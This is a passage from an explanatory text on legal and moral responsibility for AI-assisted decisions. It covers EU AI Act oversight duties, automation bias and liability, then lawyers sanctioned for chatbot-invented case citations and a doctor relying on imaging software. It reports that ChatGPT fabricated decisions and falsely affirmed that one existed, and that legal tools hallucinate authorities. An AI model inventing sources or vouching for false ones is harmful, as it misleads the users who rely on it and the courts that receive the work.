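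Due diligence has roughly five parts. A bank has to look for risks it can reasonably foresee, such as confusing two customers with the same name, and take reasonable precautions against them, such as comparing dates of birth. Once the software is in use, the bank has to monitor the results, because some errors show up only across many files. It has to correct the errors it finds, which may mean reopening old refusals as well as repairing the software. It has to keep records, because otherwise nobody can later check whether it did the other four things.

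Even a bank that does all this may refuse the wrong person, while a careless one may avoid doing so for years by luck. It is hard to say how much care is reasonable, since every precaution takes time or money and no bank can adopt them all.

### The Learned Hand formula

A well-known answer comes from an American case about a barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and it sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that this depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

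B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours in daylight, since the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic.

Suppose Amir's bank refuses 10,000 applications a year on the software's advice and is considering having another officer review each refusal. Each review would cost €10 in staff time. About 2% of refusals are mistaken, and each mistake costs the applicant an average of €3,000 in lost deposits and more expensive loans elsewhere.

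P should be the probability that a review prevents a mistaken refusal, since a review helps only if the reviewer catches the mistake. If reviewers catch half the mistakes, P is 1%, and each review prevents an expected loss of 1% of €3,000, or €30. Using 2% would give €60, which overstates the value of a review. Over a year, the bank would spend €100,000 to spare its applicants €300,000 in expected losses.

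| Share of mistakes that reviewers catch | Cost per review (B) | Expected loss prevented (P × L) | Does the bank owe a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | €10 | €30 | Yes |
| One in six | €10 | €10 | Borderline |
| One in ten | €10 | €6 | No |

A bank that gives reviewers so little time that they approve almost everything, as in the last row, may still have to provide a better review. The formula doesn't require the rushed review, but it also applies to better precautions. If €5 of extra staff time per file would raise the catch rate from one in ten to one in two, a €15 review would prevent €30 of loss, so the formula would require it.

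It could also start where mistakes are most common. Suppose 1,000 of the refusals concern people with common names and include 120 of the year's 200 mistakes. If reviewers catch half the mistakes, checking those files costs €10,000 and prevents €180,000 of loss. Checking the other 9,000 costs €90,000 and prevents €120,000, which is still worthwhile, but much less clearly.

### Unknown probabilities and harms without a price

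These figures are invented, and a real bank would struggle to find real ones. It rarely learns which refusals were mistaken, because the applicants it rejects have no chance to repay. It could re-examine a sample of old refusals, but that costs money too, and a bank that never checks can truthfully say that it does not know P. If it had a duty to check, it is to blame for not knowing. A duty to monitor must therefore be in place before the formula is applied.

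The loss can be even harder to estimate than the probability. A sum of €3,000 might cover Amir's deposit but not the loss of the home he had chosen or the insult of being treated as a defaulter. Some losses look small in money only because the victim is poor. The formula also adds up costs and benefits that fall on different people. The bank saves the €10 and the applicant bears the loss, so a bank that skips a review costing slightly more than the expected loss it would prevent is saving money at its applicants' expense.

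*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds a similar tension in European law. Product safety law is based on the assumption that regulators can measure harm and compare it with an acceptable level of risk. Fundamental rights law instead depends on whether an interference with someone's rights is proportionate. The EU AI Act combines the two approaches.

### What applies now

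Most of the Act's duties of care concern "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems used in credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, so the duties would apply to the software that rejected Amir.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

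Until then, the bank must still obey banking, data-protection and negligence law, but no regulator can fine it for breaching the high-risk duties. The delay matters less for moral blame, because the Act has included a warning about automation bias since 2024. A bank that ignores the problem in 2026 can hardly claim it was unforeseeable.

### The designer's duties

Article 9 requires a risk-management process. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, the process has four steps:

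1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate the risks that may arise from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate further risks that come to light from monitoring the system after its release.
4. Adopt suitable measures against the risks identified in the first step.

If a designer can foresee that busy loan officers will approve scores without reading the warnings, it must take that misuse into account and cannot simply blame Ruth for being busy. Teichmann adds in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the measures must reflect the state of the art, so a precaution that was once enough may be too little a few years later.

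Under Article 13, the designer must also make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The European Commission's *Article 13* includes clear and comprehensive instructions in this duty. For Amir's bank, useful instructions would explain that the software matches credit files by name and state how often it mismatches common names.

Article 14 concerns human oversight. The designer must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the design must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

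- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

This list covers much of the power and knowledge an overseer needs, but not how much time she should have for each case.

When software identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as their face, the same article requires two qualified people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. There is no equivalent rule for loan refusals, so a bank has to decide whether a second review is worth the cost.

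### The deployer's duties, and what is left to the user

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties as a deployer. The bank must follow the designer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

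The deployer must also monitor the system. A deployer that has reason to think normal use may create a serious enough risk must inform the designer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. Helen, the manager who read that the software often confused people with common names, may well have had reason to think so. Under these rules she could not leave the software running and expect her officers to catch the errors.

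Ruth has almost no duties under these articles. They address the designer and the deployer, and mention users like her mainly as people whom others must train and equip. A self-employed professional who uses a high-risk system at work can be both deployer and user. Ruth's duty to check dates of birth comes from her employment contract, the bank's procedures and the ordinary law of negligence.

Even so, the Act affects whether she can be blamed. If the bank trains her, gives her time and shows her both dates of birth, she has little excuse for not comparing them.

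### Who has to counter automation bias

Article 14 requires designers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first time EU law has named a cognitive bias. They find the choice odd, since people who oversee AI are prone to other biases, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust software even when it is more accurate than a person.

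They also argue that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. A person's tendency to over-rely on software depends on tiredness, training, workload, the difficulty of the task, the interface and the people around them. The designer controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the other factors. Yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

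The proposed solution is to read the two articles together. Overseers need competence and support, and the Act explicitly mentions automation bias, so deployers must plausibly also make overseers aware of this bias, as far as deployers control its causes. This interpretation is sensible, but no court is bound to accept it.

Awareness may not help much. Ruth can know all about automation bias and still be unable to compare two records properly in three minutes. Reducing her workload would make the bias less likely without making her more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that designers will treat the duty as a requirement to issue a notice. They think Article 14 demands more, because it requires oversight to be effective, and they want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Testing a planned oversight arrangement for automation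 bias might be the best precaution, though they doubt legislators will require anything so expensive for every system.

Proving a breach would also be hard. A single mistaken refusal does not show that Ruth deferred to the software, since she might have made the same mistake without it. Psychologists usually establish bias from many decisions, often in experiments, and a court is unlikely to pay for an experiment that recreates Ruth's work. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine records. If time stamps show that she confirmed forty refusals in ten minutes, an expert could reasonably conclude that she was not checking them.

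People sometimes disagree about what the right decision would have been. Suppose a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so that women's selection rate is 75% of men's. If the designer treats anything below 80% as a sign of unfairness, this result counts as a warning to the overseer. But the employer may still judge the process fair, and discrimination law may apply a third test. An overseer who accepts the software's list might be showing automation bias or might disagree with the designer's threshold.

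A system in a high-risk field is exempt from these duties if its designer decides that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports human judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can lead people to defer to such a system, so that its output becomes the real decision. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the Commission's draft guidelines partly address this, because adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

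### Compensation without fault

Fining the bank under the AI Act would not pay for Amir's flat. Compensation comes from liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, without proof of fault. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, so a careful designer can owe compensation without being to blame.

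The victim normally still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is difficult when the evidence is on the manufacturer's servers. Suppose an AI-controlled boiler overheats and burns a tenant. Once the tenant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the control logs.

If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court will presume that the boiler was defective. It will also presume this if she shows that the boiler broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If she gets the logs but the software is too complex for her to prove her case without excessive difficulty, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her burns, was likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

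The directive does not require fault, but it gives manufacturers practical reasons to exercise due diligence. A firm with poor records will find it harder to rebut a presumption, and one that breaks a safety rule makes the victim's case easier to prove. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could matter in this way once they apply.

The directive works through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the old rules continue to govern earlier ones. If a state misses the deadline, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

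The directive would do little for Amir even in a state that acted on time. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not the purely financial loss of being refused a loan. He would have to sue under ordinary national law and, in most cases, prove that someone was at fault.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with fault-based claims of this kind. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor. Someone burned by a boiler will therefore get more help proving their claim than someone wrongly labelled a defaulter by software.

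### Whether compliance shows that no one was at fault

Suppose the high-risk duties already applied, and Amir's bank could show that it had met them all. It had trained its overseers, kept its logs and followed the designer's instructions. The bank might argue that nobody there could be at fault. This argument has some force, because organisations need to know in advance what the law expects of them, and it seems unfair to blame someone for omitting a precaution that detailed rules did not mention.

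But many of the rules are too general to support this defence. Article 26 requires the "necessary" support for overseers, and Article 14 requires measures "commensurate" with the risk. An inspector checking the bank's compliance would have to judge whether forty files a day left Ruth enough time. The inspector would then already be deciding much of whether the bank took reasonable care, so the bank cannot settle that question by pointing to its compliance.

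An organisation can satisfy a more definite rule without taking much care. Under Article 26, a bank meets its general duty to monitor an AI system if it complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law. A bank could follow those rules without ever counting how often the software confuses two people. Lawyers may treat the monitoring duty as fulfilled even though the bank has failed to look for a foreseeable error.

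An oversight arrangement that looks adequate when described can still give a person very little to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory to distinguish three arrangements. In "trivial monitoring", a person can only let the system proceed or stop it. In an "endpoint action", the system does its work and then hands over to a person, whose answer becomes the output. In an "involved interaction", the person and the machine pass the task back and forth. Chiodo and colleagues count a question to the person as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, not counting the option to stop the system.

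They illustrate this with a route planner, which might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or take her input throughout. If Ruth can only confirm a refusal or halt the process, she is doing trivial monitoring, however well the bank has trained her. Chiodo and colleagues argue that UK and EU law takes too little account of these differences and may make overseers scapegoats. An auditor should therefore check what Ruth's answers could change, as well as whether she signed the form.

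Under product liability law too, a manufacturer that obeyed all the rules can still be liable for a defective product. It can escape liability if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, as when the law required the feature that caused the harm.

Compliance is still evidence of care, and sometimes good evidence. It may also excuse individuals. If the bank tested the software properly and told Ruth that it matched people by date of birth, she could normally rely on that, much as doctors may rely on competent colleagues. This would not automatically excuse the bank.

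### Whether heavier penalties improve oversight

If overseers are careless because mistakes cost them little, an obvious remedy is to make mistakes cost more. Economic models give this idea some support. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a person who earns a reward for a correct decision, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and has to make an effort to decide independently. A rational person who trusts the AI accepts its advice when

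AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort cost ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose Ruth would pay €2 to avoid the effort of deciding for herself, and the reward and penalty are €10 each. The last term is then 2 ÷ (10 + 10), or 10 percentage points, so she will accept the software's advice even if she is up to 10 points more accurate than the software. Raising the penalty to €30 reduces this margin to 5 points, so she will decide for herself more often.

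However, a larger penalty for wrong decisions works only if she is more accurate than the software. If the software is right more often, following it is already her safest way to avoid a penalty, and a larger one gives her no reason to stop. *When Thinking Pays Off* instead proposes a bonus for independent decisions.

An overseer can also help by catching the software's errors, even if she could not do the whole job better alone. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models this situation with a worker who is more likely to catch the AI's errors when she puts in more effort. It cites a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon that, under certain payment schemes, the cost of keeping people attentive can grow rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate.

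Penalties on overseers become less practical as the software improves, which is also when automation bias is likely to be strongest. Suppose a check takes effort that Ruth values at €2 and always reveals an error if there is one. If the software is wrong once in 50 files, checking is worth her while only if the penalty for each missed error exceeds €100. If it is wrong once in 5,000 files, the penalty has to exceed €10,000. If the bank also discovers only one in ten of the errors she misses, the penalty has to exceed €100,000, which she probably could not pay.

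An employer could reward workers for checking the AI's output. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), rewarding observable checking makes workers less likely to delegate blindly and narrows the range of cases in which AI lowers the quality of their work. The benefit varies with the worker's ability, and the result comes from a model with chosen parameters, not from a workplace. A real employer would also have to make sure that workers were checking the files rather than just clicking through them.

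Penalties can also distort judgement. If the bank punishes Ruth only for wrongful refusals, she may approve people who cannot repay. Laux and Ruschemeier raise a similar concern that measures against automation bias may lead overseers to discount an AI system's output too heavily. Many failures are outside the overseer's control. Chiodo and colleagues list five sources of failure: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures. A penalty on Ruth directly affects only one of these. The bank can change her workload and demand a better screen, so a penalty on the bank is more likely to improve both.

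### How large a penalty courts will enforce

Bauer models penalties that a firm agrees to in a contract, not fines on individual overseers. Suppose Amir's bank hires a firm to audit its lending. The firm uses AI and says that skilled people oversee it, but the bank cannot tell from the finished audit whether this is true. The firm can make the claim credible by promising to pay if the audit fails.

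For this to work, the promised sum must be large enough to compensate the bank on average, even though the bank will not always be able to prove a failure. If a failure would cost €100,000 and the bank could prove it half the time, the sum must be at least €200,000. The firm must also be able to pay the sum, and a court must be willing to enforce it. Failures become harder to prove when the firm's reviewers use the same AI model as the system they review, because both may make the same mistakes.

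Courts in some countries enforce more than the actual loss if the penalty protects a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would count the maintenance of human backup as such an interest, but only where promises of this kind would actually distinguish firms that have it from firms that do not. That depends on how large a penalty people expect courts to enforce. The expectation therefore feeds back on itself:

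m′ = 1 + λF(m)

Here m is the penalty that people currently expect courts to enforce, as a multiple of the loss, and m′ is the penalty they expect next. F(m) is the share of cases in which a penalty of m is enough to make the promise credible, and λ is the most that courts will add above the loss. If people expect courts to enforce only the loss, no promise is credible, courts see no interest to protect, and the multiple stays at 1.

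For England, Bauer sets λ at 3 and finds a tipping point at 1.77. An expected multiple above that point rises towards 4, and one below it falls back to 1. Losing insurance can cause such a fall, because firms that cannot pay large penalties cannot make credible promises. In one simulation, cutting cover to 1.5 times the loss pushes the expected multiple below the tipping point in the third period, and the multiple does not recover when insurers restore the cover. A cut that lasts only one period does no permanent damage.

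In this model, legislators and firms cannot improve oversight simply by writing larger numbers into contracts, but this result depends on assumptions that may be false. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest. The English value of λ comes from a case unrelated to AI, in which courts upheld a default interest rate four times the standard rate. The tipping point also depends on courts enforcing the maximum multiple whenever they recognise the interest, and would disappear if they enforced only the multiple that people expected.

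A computer has verified part of the mathematics, but that cannot show that judges behave as the model assumes. Firms could also avoid the ceiling by drafting the promise as a price adjustment instead of a penalty, which would limit the harm from the ceiling to the cost of redrafting. The model is a reason to doubt that larger contract penalties will always make human backup more credible. It does not estimate how Ruth, or any other individual overseer, would respond to a fine.

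## The lawyer and the invented citations

Ruth could compare two dates of birth, but she might still have missed an error deeper in the credit data. A lawyer who cites an earlier court decision is better placed to catch a mistake, because anyone with internet access can usually find out within minutes whether the decision exists. Lawyers in England and the United States support their arguments with such decisions, and chatbots sometimes invent them, complete with judges, dates and quotations. These inventions are usually called "hallucinations". Of the people in the six cases, the lawyer who cites an invented decision in a court filing is the easiest to blame.

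### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it was too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty with a two-year time limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and believed was a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then to provide case law, then to "show me more cases", and ChatGPT gave him decisions that did not exist.

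Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, gives the sequence of events:

- **1 March.** Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief. LoDuca had read it for style and looked up none of the cases.
- **15 March.** Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz unread, and neither man withdrew the brief.
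- **11 and 12 April.** The judge, who could not find several of the cases either, ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation.
- **25 April.** LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. It attached excerpts of the invented decisions, which also came from ChatGPT.
- **25 May.** Schwartz admitted where the cases came from, three weeks after the judge had threatened sanctions.

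Six of the decisions did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a man the airline had kept off an overbooked flight.

In June, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made the lawyers write to Mata and to each judge named as an author of the fake decisions. He had no objection to lawyers using a reliable AI tool. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he could impose them only if he found bad faith. He found it partly in "conscious avoidance", which means being aware that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and kept quiet. LoDuca had sworn to the truth of a document without making any inquiry.

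The case against Schwartz therefore grew stronger over time. He testified that he had not realised on 1 March that ChatGPT could invent a case, and Castel accepted that sloppy research alone would have been unreasonable but not bad faith. Rosen and Zimmerman, who think blame must trace back to knowing wrongdoing, might excuse that first filing. The April affidavit would be much harder for them to excuse, because by then Schwartz had seen Avianca's reply and understood that the judge could not find the cases either. His testimony leaves open whether he had searched for *Varghese* before 1 March. If he had, even the first filing is hard to excuse.

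### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

Two years later, the English High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) dealt with two lawyers who had cited fictitious cases. Frederick Ayinde was challenging a London council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five non-existent cases and misstated the effect of a statute, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI use in the legal industry* (2025). She told an earlier judge that she had copied one of the cases from a list she kept. Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court* reports that he replied that he did not understand how this explanation made sense. She later accepted that the citations might have come from AI summaries of search results.

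In *Al-Haroun*, the client did the research using public AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it. Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error* notes that Hussain admitted he had not verified the cases independently. The court declined to start contempt proceedings against either lawyer but referred both to their regulators, according to Law360's *England and Wales High Court rebukes lawyers for non-existent AI-generated authorities* (2025).

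Forey argued that the legal principles in her document were sound even if the cases were wrong. The judges thought this missed the point. They also held that a lack of textbooks or subscriptions would be only marginal mitigation, because she could have searched the National Archives' website or visited a law library.

The judgment confirmed that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. Bristows' *Divisional court delivers stark warning on AI use* notes that this duty also covers research they take from someone else, which Hussain failed to check. Law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands these obligations. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) adds that courts will ask in future whether they did.

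### Why a cheap check removes the excuse

The lawyers clearly met the control condition. Matthias argued that nobody can justly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour nobody can predict. Schwartz could not predict what ChatGPT would write, but he could still prevent the harm, because an invented case does no harm in court until someone files it. He and LoDuca decided what to file and had weeks to withdraw it.

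The knowledge condition is easier to meet than it looks, because a lawyer who misses invented citations is culpably ignorant even though the tool is opaque. The lawyer cannot tell from the workings of a language model which citations it has invented, but can look up whether a case called *Varghese* appears on page 1339 of a particular volume. Looking up a reference is easier than checking a program's reading of a scan, which may require a doctor to read the whole scan again.

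The Learned Hand formula gives the same answer. Suppose a lawyer bills $300 an hour and needs two minutes to look up a case, so each check costs $10. If one citation in a hundred is invented, the check is worth making whenever an invented citation would cost other people more than $1,000. An opposing lawyer who bills at the same rate would lose $1,200 by spending four hours searching for a case that doesn't exist.

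The check is so easy that it is hard for a lawyer to pretend to have made it. In a New York case from April 2026, a lawyer described her usual process of comparing every citation with the primary sources. The judge, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), answered that a manual check "would have instantly shown" the fakes, and fined her $2,500.

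The check has to be independent of the tool. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that the case existed and was available on two legal databases. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an English immigration case, the Upper Tribunal judges ran a similar test on Google's AI. They asked about a fictitious decision in slightly different ways, and the AI named a different panel of judges each time.

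This argument covers whether a case exists, but not whether it supports the lawyer's point. Checking that means reading the decision, which may take an hour. The Upper Tribunal now requires lawyers who apply for judicial review to confirm that each authority exists, that the citation leads to it, and that it supports the proposition. A lawyer who has read a decision can be honestly mistaken about whether it supports the proposition, because careful lawyers disagree about what decisions mean, but a lawyer who never opened it has no such defence.

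### More than two thousand cases

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI. It grew by about five entries a day, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. The list does not show how often lawyers make this mistake, because it omits false citations that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings involve AI.

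Publicity on this scale weakens the plea that Schwartz made in 2023. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over a brief with seven fabricated or misrepresented quotations. A law clerk had caught other such errors in a first draft, so the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," the judge wrote (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A lawyer who knows of the risk may not know which citation is false, but he can find out by looking each one up.

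Courts now respond far more harshly to lawyers who ignore warnings. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence brief did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. When the judge demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did his next brief. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

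The default judgment also shows that people who are not to blame can suffer legal consequences. The client had hired a lawyer so that it would not have to check the law.

### A junior under a deadline

Suppose a junior lawyer receives a brief with sixty citations an hour before it is due. At two minutes each, she can check only thirty. She did not set the deadline, but she can still delete the citations she has not checked, ask the court for more time, or tell her supervisor that half of them are unverified. If she does none of these, she deserves some blame, though less than someone who had all week. If she warns her supervisor and he tells her to file anyway, most of the blame is his.

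Courts make similar allowances. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over AI-generated authorities but fined only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Castel also discussed an earlier case in which a junior lawyer escaped sanctions after relying on a client's signed statement and his own firm's files, which he had no reason to suspect were false. LoDuca, by contrast, knew that Schwartz was working in an unfamiliar area of law with poor research tools.

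In the immigration case, the solicitor Zubair Rasheed filed a document without checking it. His brother, a junior caseworker, had drafted it, and it contained false citations. Rasheed told the Upper Tribunal that his staff had no means of using AI at work, and the judges pointed out that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. They referred him to his regulator. In their view, a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses his own, because the supervisor has also failed to help the junior develop.

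That reasoning applies best to a supervisor who gave no warning and made no checks. A supervisor who trained the junior, gave them enough time and checked a sample of the citations could reasonably claim to have been diligent, at least until a check found a fake one.

A firm can also have to pay without being at fault. In *Mata*, the firm shared the penalty because American federal rules make a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. To blame the firm as well, one would have to show that it did something wrong, such as having Schwartz work on a federal case without proper access to federal decisions. That failing doesn't reduce his blame much, since he knew of free websites where he could have looked up the cases.

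### A litigant without a lawyer

People who represent themselves account for most of the American cases involving hallucinated filings, according to a statement Willison quotes on his blog. Like lawyers, they control what they file, but they may not know that chatbots invent cases, how to read a citation, or where to look one up. Many turn to a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer.

The rule that Schwartz broke also binds people who represent themselves, but it requires only an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances". A tenant who types the name of a case into an ordinary search engine and finds a page that seems to confirm it has arguably done enough, though a lawyer who did the same would not have. If she repeats the citation after the other side replies that the case does not exist, inexperience is no longer much of an excuse, because she then has the same reason to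 look again that Schwartz had in March 2023.

Charlotin's early entries show that outcomes vary. In 2023, an Australian court dismissed the appeal of a man who had cited fictitious authorities, but it did not penalize him. The same year, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's legal fees. To be fair to the opponent, a court must disregard a false citation whether or not it blames anyone for it.

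### A research tool sold as reliable

Specialist legal research tools usually search a database of real decisions and pass the results to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This should make wholly invented cases rarer, but the model can still misdescribe a real one. Stanford researchers tested leading tools of this kind and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). At the lower rate, a lawyer who relied on ten answers would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination, if errors are independent.

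The researchers published those results in 2025, and current products may do better. More recent evidence is less exact. The Straits Times reports that Charlotin's data suggest specialist tools are more reliable than general chatbots but still make errors. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) lists the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal databases, among the tools involved in recorded incidents. These counts cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how often lawyers use each tool without incident.

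A lawyer who pays for a specialist tool has better grounds for trusting it than Schwartz had for trusting ChatGPT. The Upper Tribunal called such software "of enormous benefit" to properly trained professionals and directed its warning about rigorous checks at non-specialist AI. Yet its new declaration covers every authority a lawyer cites, whichever tool found it. A link to the full decision makes checking even easier, so a lawyer who didn't click on it is harder to excuse.

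The vendor bears more of the blame when its product undermines the lawyer's check. Suppose a tool marks a case as "verified" and links to what appears to be the full judgment, but the tool's model made up both the case and the judgment. A lawyer who opened the link and read the text has taken reasonable care, unless something in it should have made her suspicious. The vendor is to blame if it knew this could happen and still advertised the tool as free of hallucinations. If the vendor advertised falsely but the link led nowhere, the vendor and the lawyer are both to blame, because the vendor's dishonesty does not excuse a lawyer who could see that there was no case to read.

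Better tools could eventually weaken the duty to check. If one citation in 10,000 were false, spending $10 to check a citation would be worthwhile only if an error would cost more than $100,000. A lawyer might then reasonably rely on the tool for a minor motion, as people rely on a calculator, if she had good evidence of its error rate and the court did not require her to certify each citation personally.

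## The doctor and the missed tumour

A doctor can't check whether software has missed a tumour as easily as a lawyer can look up a citation, because she has to do the work the software was meant to save. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) discusses a doctor who bases her diagnosis on an imaging system that fails to mark cancerous tissue, so she wrongly concludes that the patient does not have cancer. Doctors call this error a false negative.

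Suppose the doctor is a radiologist called Nora and the scan is a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Nora had control over the outcome because she could have studied the image more closely or ordered another test. So whether she is to blame depends on whether she should have known the result was wrong, which depends on how far she was entitled to trust the system.

### The principle of confidence

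Verdicchio and Perin answer with a rule that lawyers already apply to road traffic and surgical teams, the "principle of confidence". Someone in a shared activity may assume that the others are taking the care their roles require, and she has no duty to keep checking on them. For example, a driver with a green light may assume that the cross traffic will stop. She may no longer assume this when concrete and evident signs show that someone is not taking due care. If she sees a lorry speeding towards the red light, she must brake, even though the lorry driver is the one breaking the law.

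By the same rule, a doctor may normally rely on a diagnostic system whose designers have tested and certified it. If there are clear signs of an error, she acquires a duty to contradict the system. Verdicchio and Perin mention three situations in which her confidence is no longer justified:

- **Off-label use.** She uses the system for something outside its authorisation, such as running software for routine screening on a patient who has already found a lump.
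- **Serious doubts.** She has concrete reasons to think the system is unreliable but follows it anyway.
- **Unfamiliar outputs.** The results differ significantly from those she has become used to. She must then verify that the machine is working, if necessary with help from its designers.

The first of these requires some diligence before Nora sees any patients, since she cannot recognise off-label use without knowing what the label says. The third concerns patterns more than single scans. If the software normally flags one mammogram in twenty, the chance of it flagging none of the last 200 is less than one in 25,000, assuming the cases are independent. Nora should notice such a run, even if each result looks plausible by itself.

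Under this principle, Nora may rely on the system by default. She does not have to prove that she was right to trust it, and a critic who faults her has to point to a sign that she ignored. Verdicchio and Perin add that she takes moral responsibility for the final decision even where she has no legal liability. If no sign was available to her, this responsibility is best understood as answerability without blame.

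The principle normally governs relations between people, who have duties of care. Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge the difficulty that software has no such duties. The natural reply is that Nora's confidence is in the people who built, tested and supplied the system.

### Everyone behind one diagnosis

There can be many of these people. Verdicchio and Perin describe a research system that looks for malformations of the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. An MRI scanner produces the image, a program cleans it, and a further step rescales it to match an average brain. The system then measures features such as area and thickness and compares them with those of earlier patients, whom doctors had classified as healthy or ill. If the new measurements are far enough from the healthy ones, the system flags the patient.

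Each contributor could cause a false negative. The last two rows apply only to deep learning, in which a neural network learns from labelled images without anyone specifying what to measure.

| Person or organisation | Error that could hide the disease |
|---|---|
| Maker of the scanner | A malfunction keeps the malformation out of the image |
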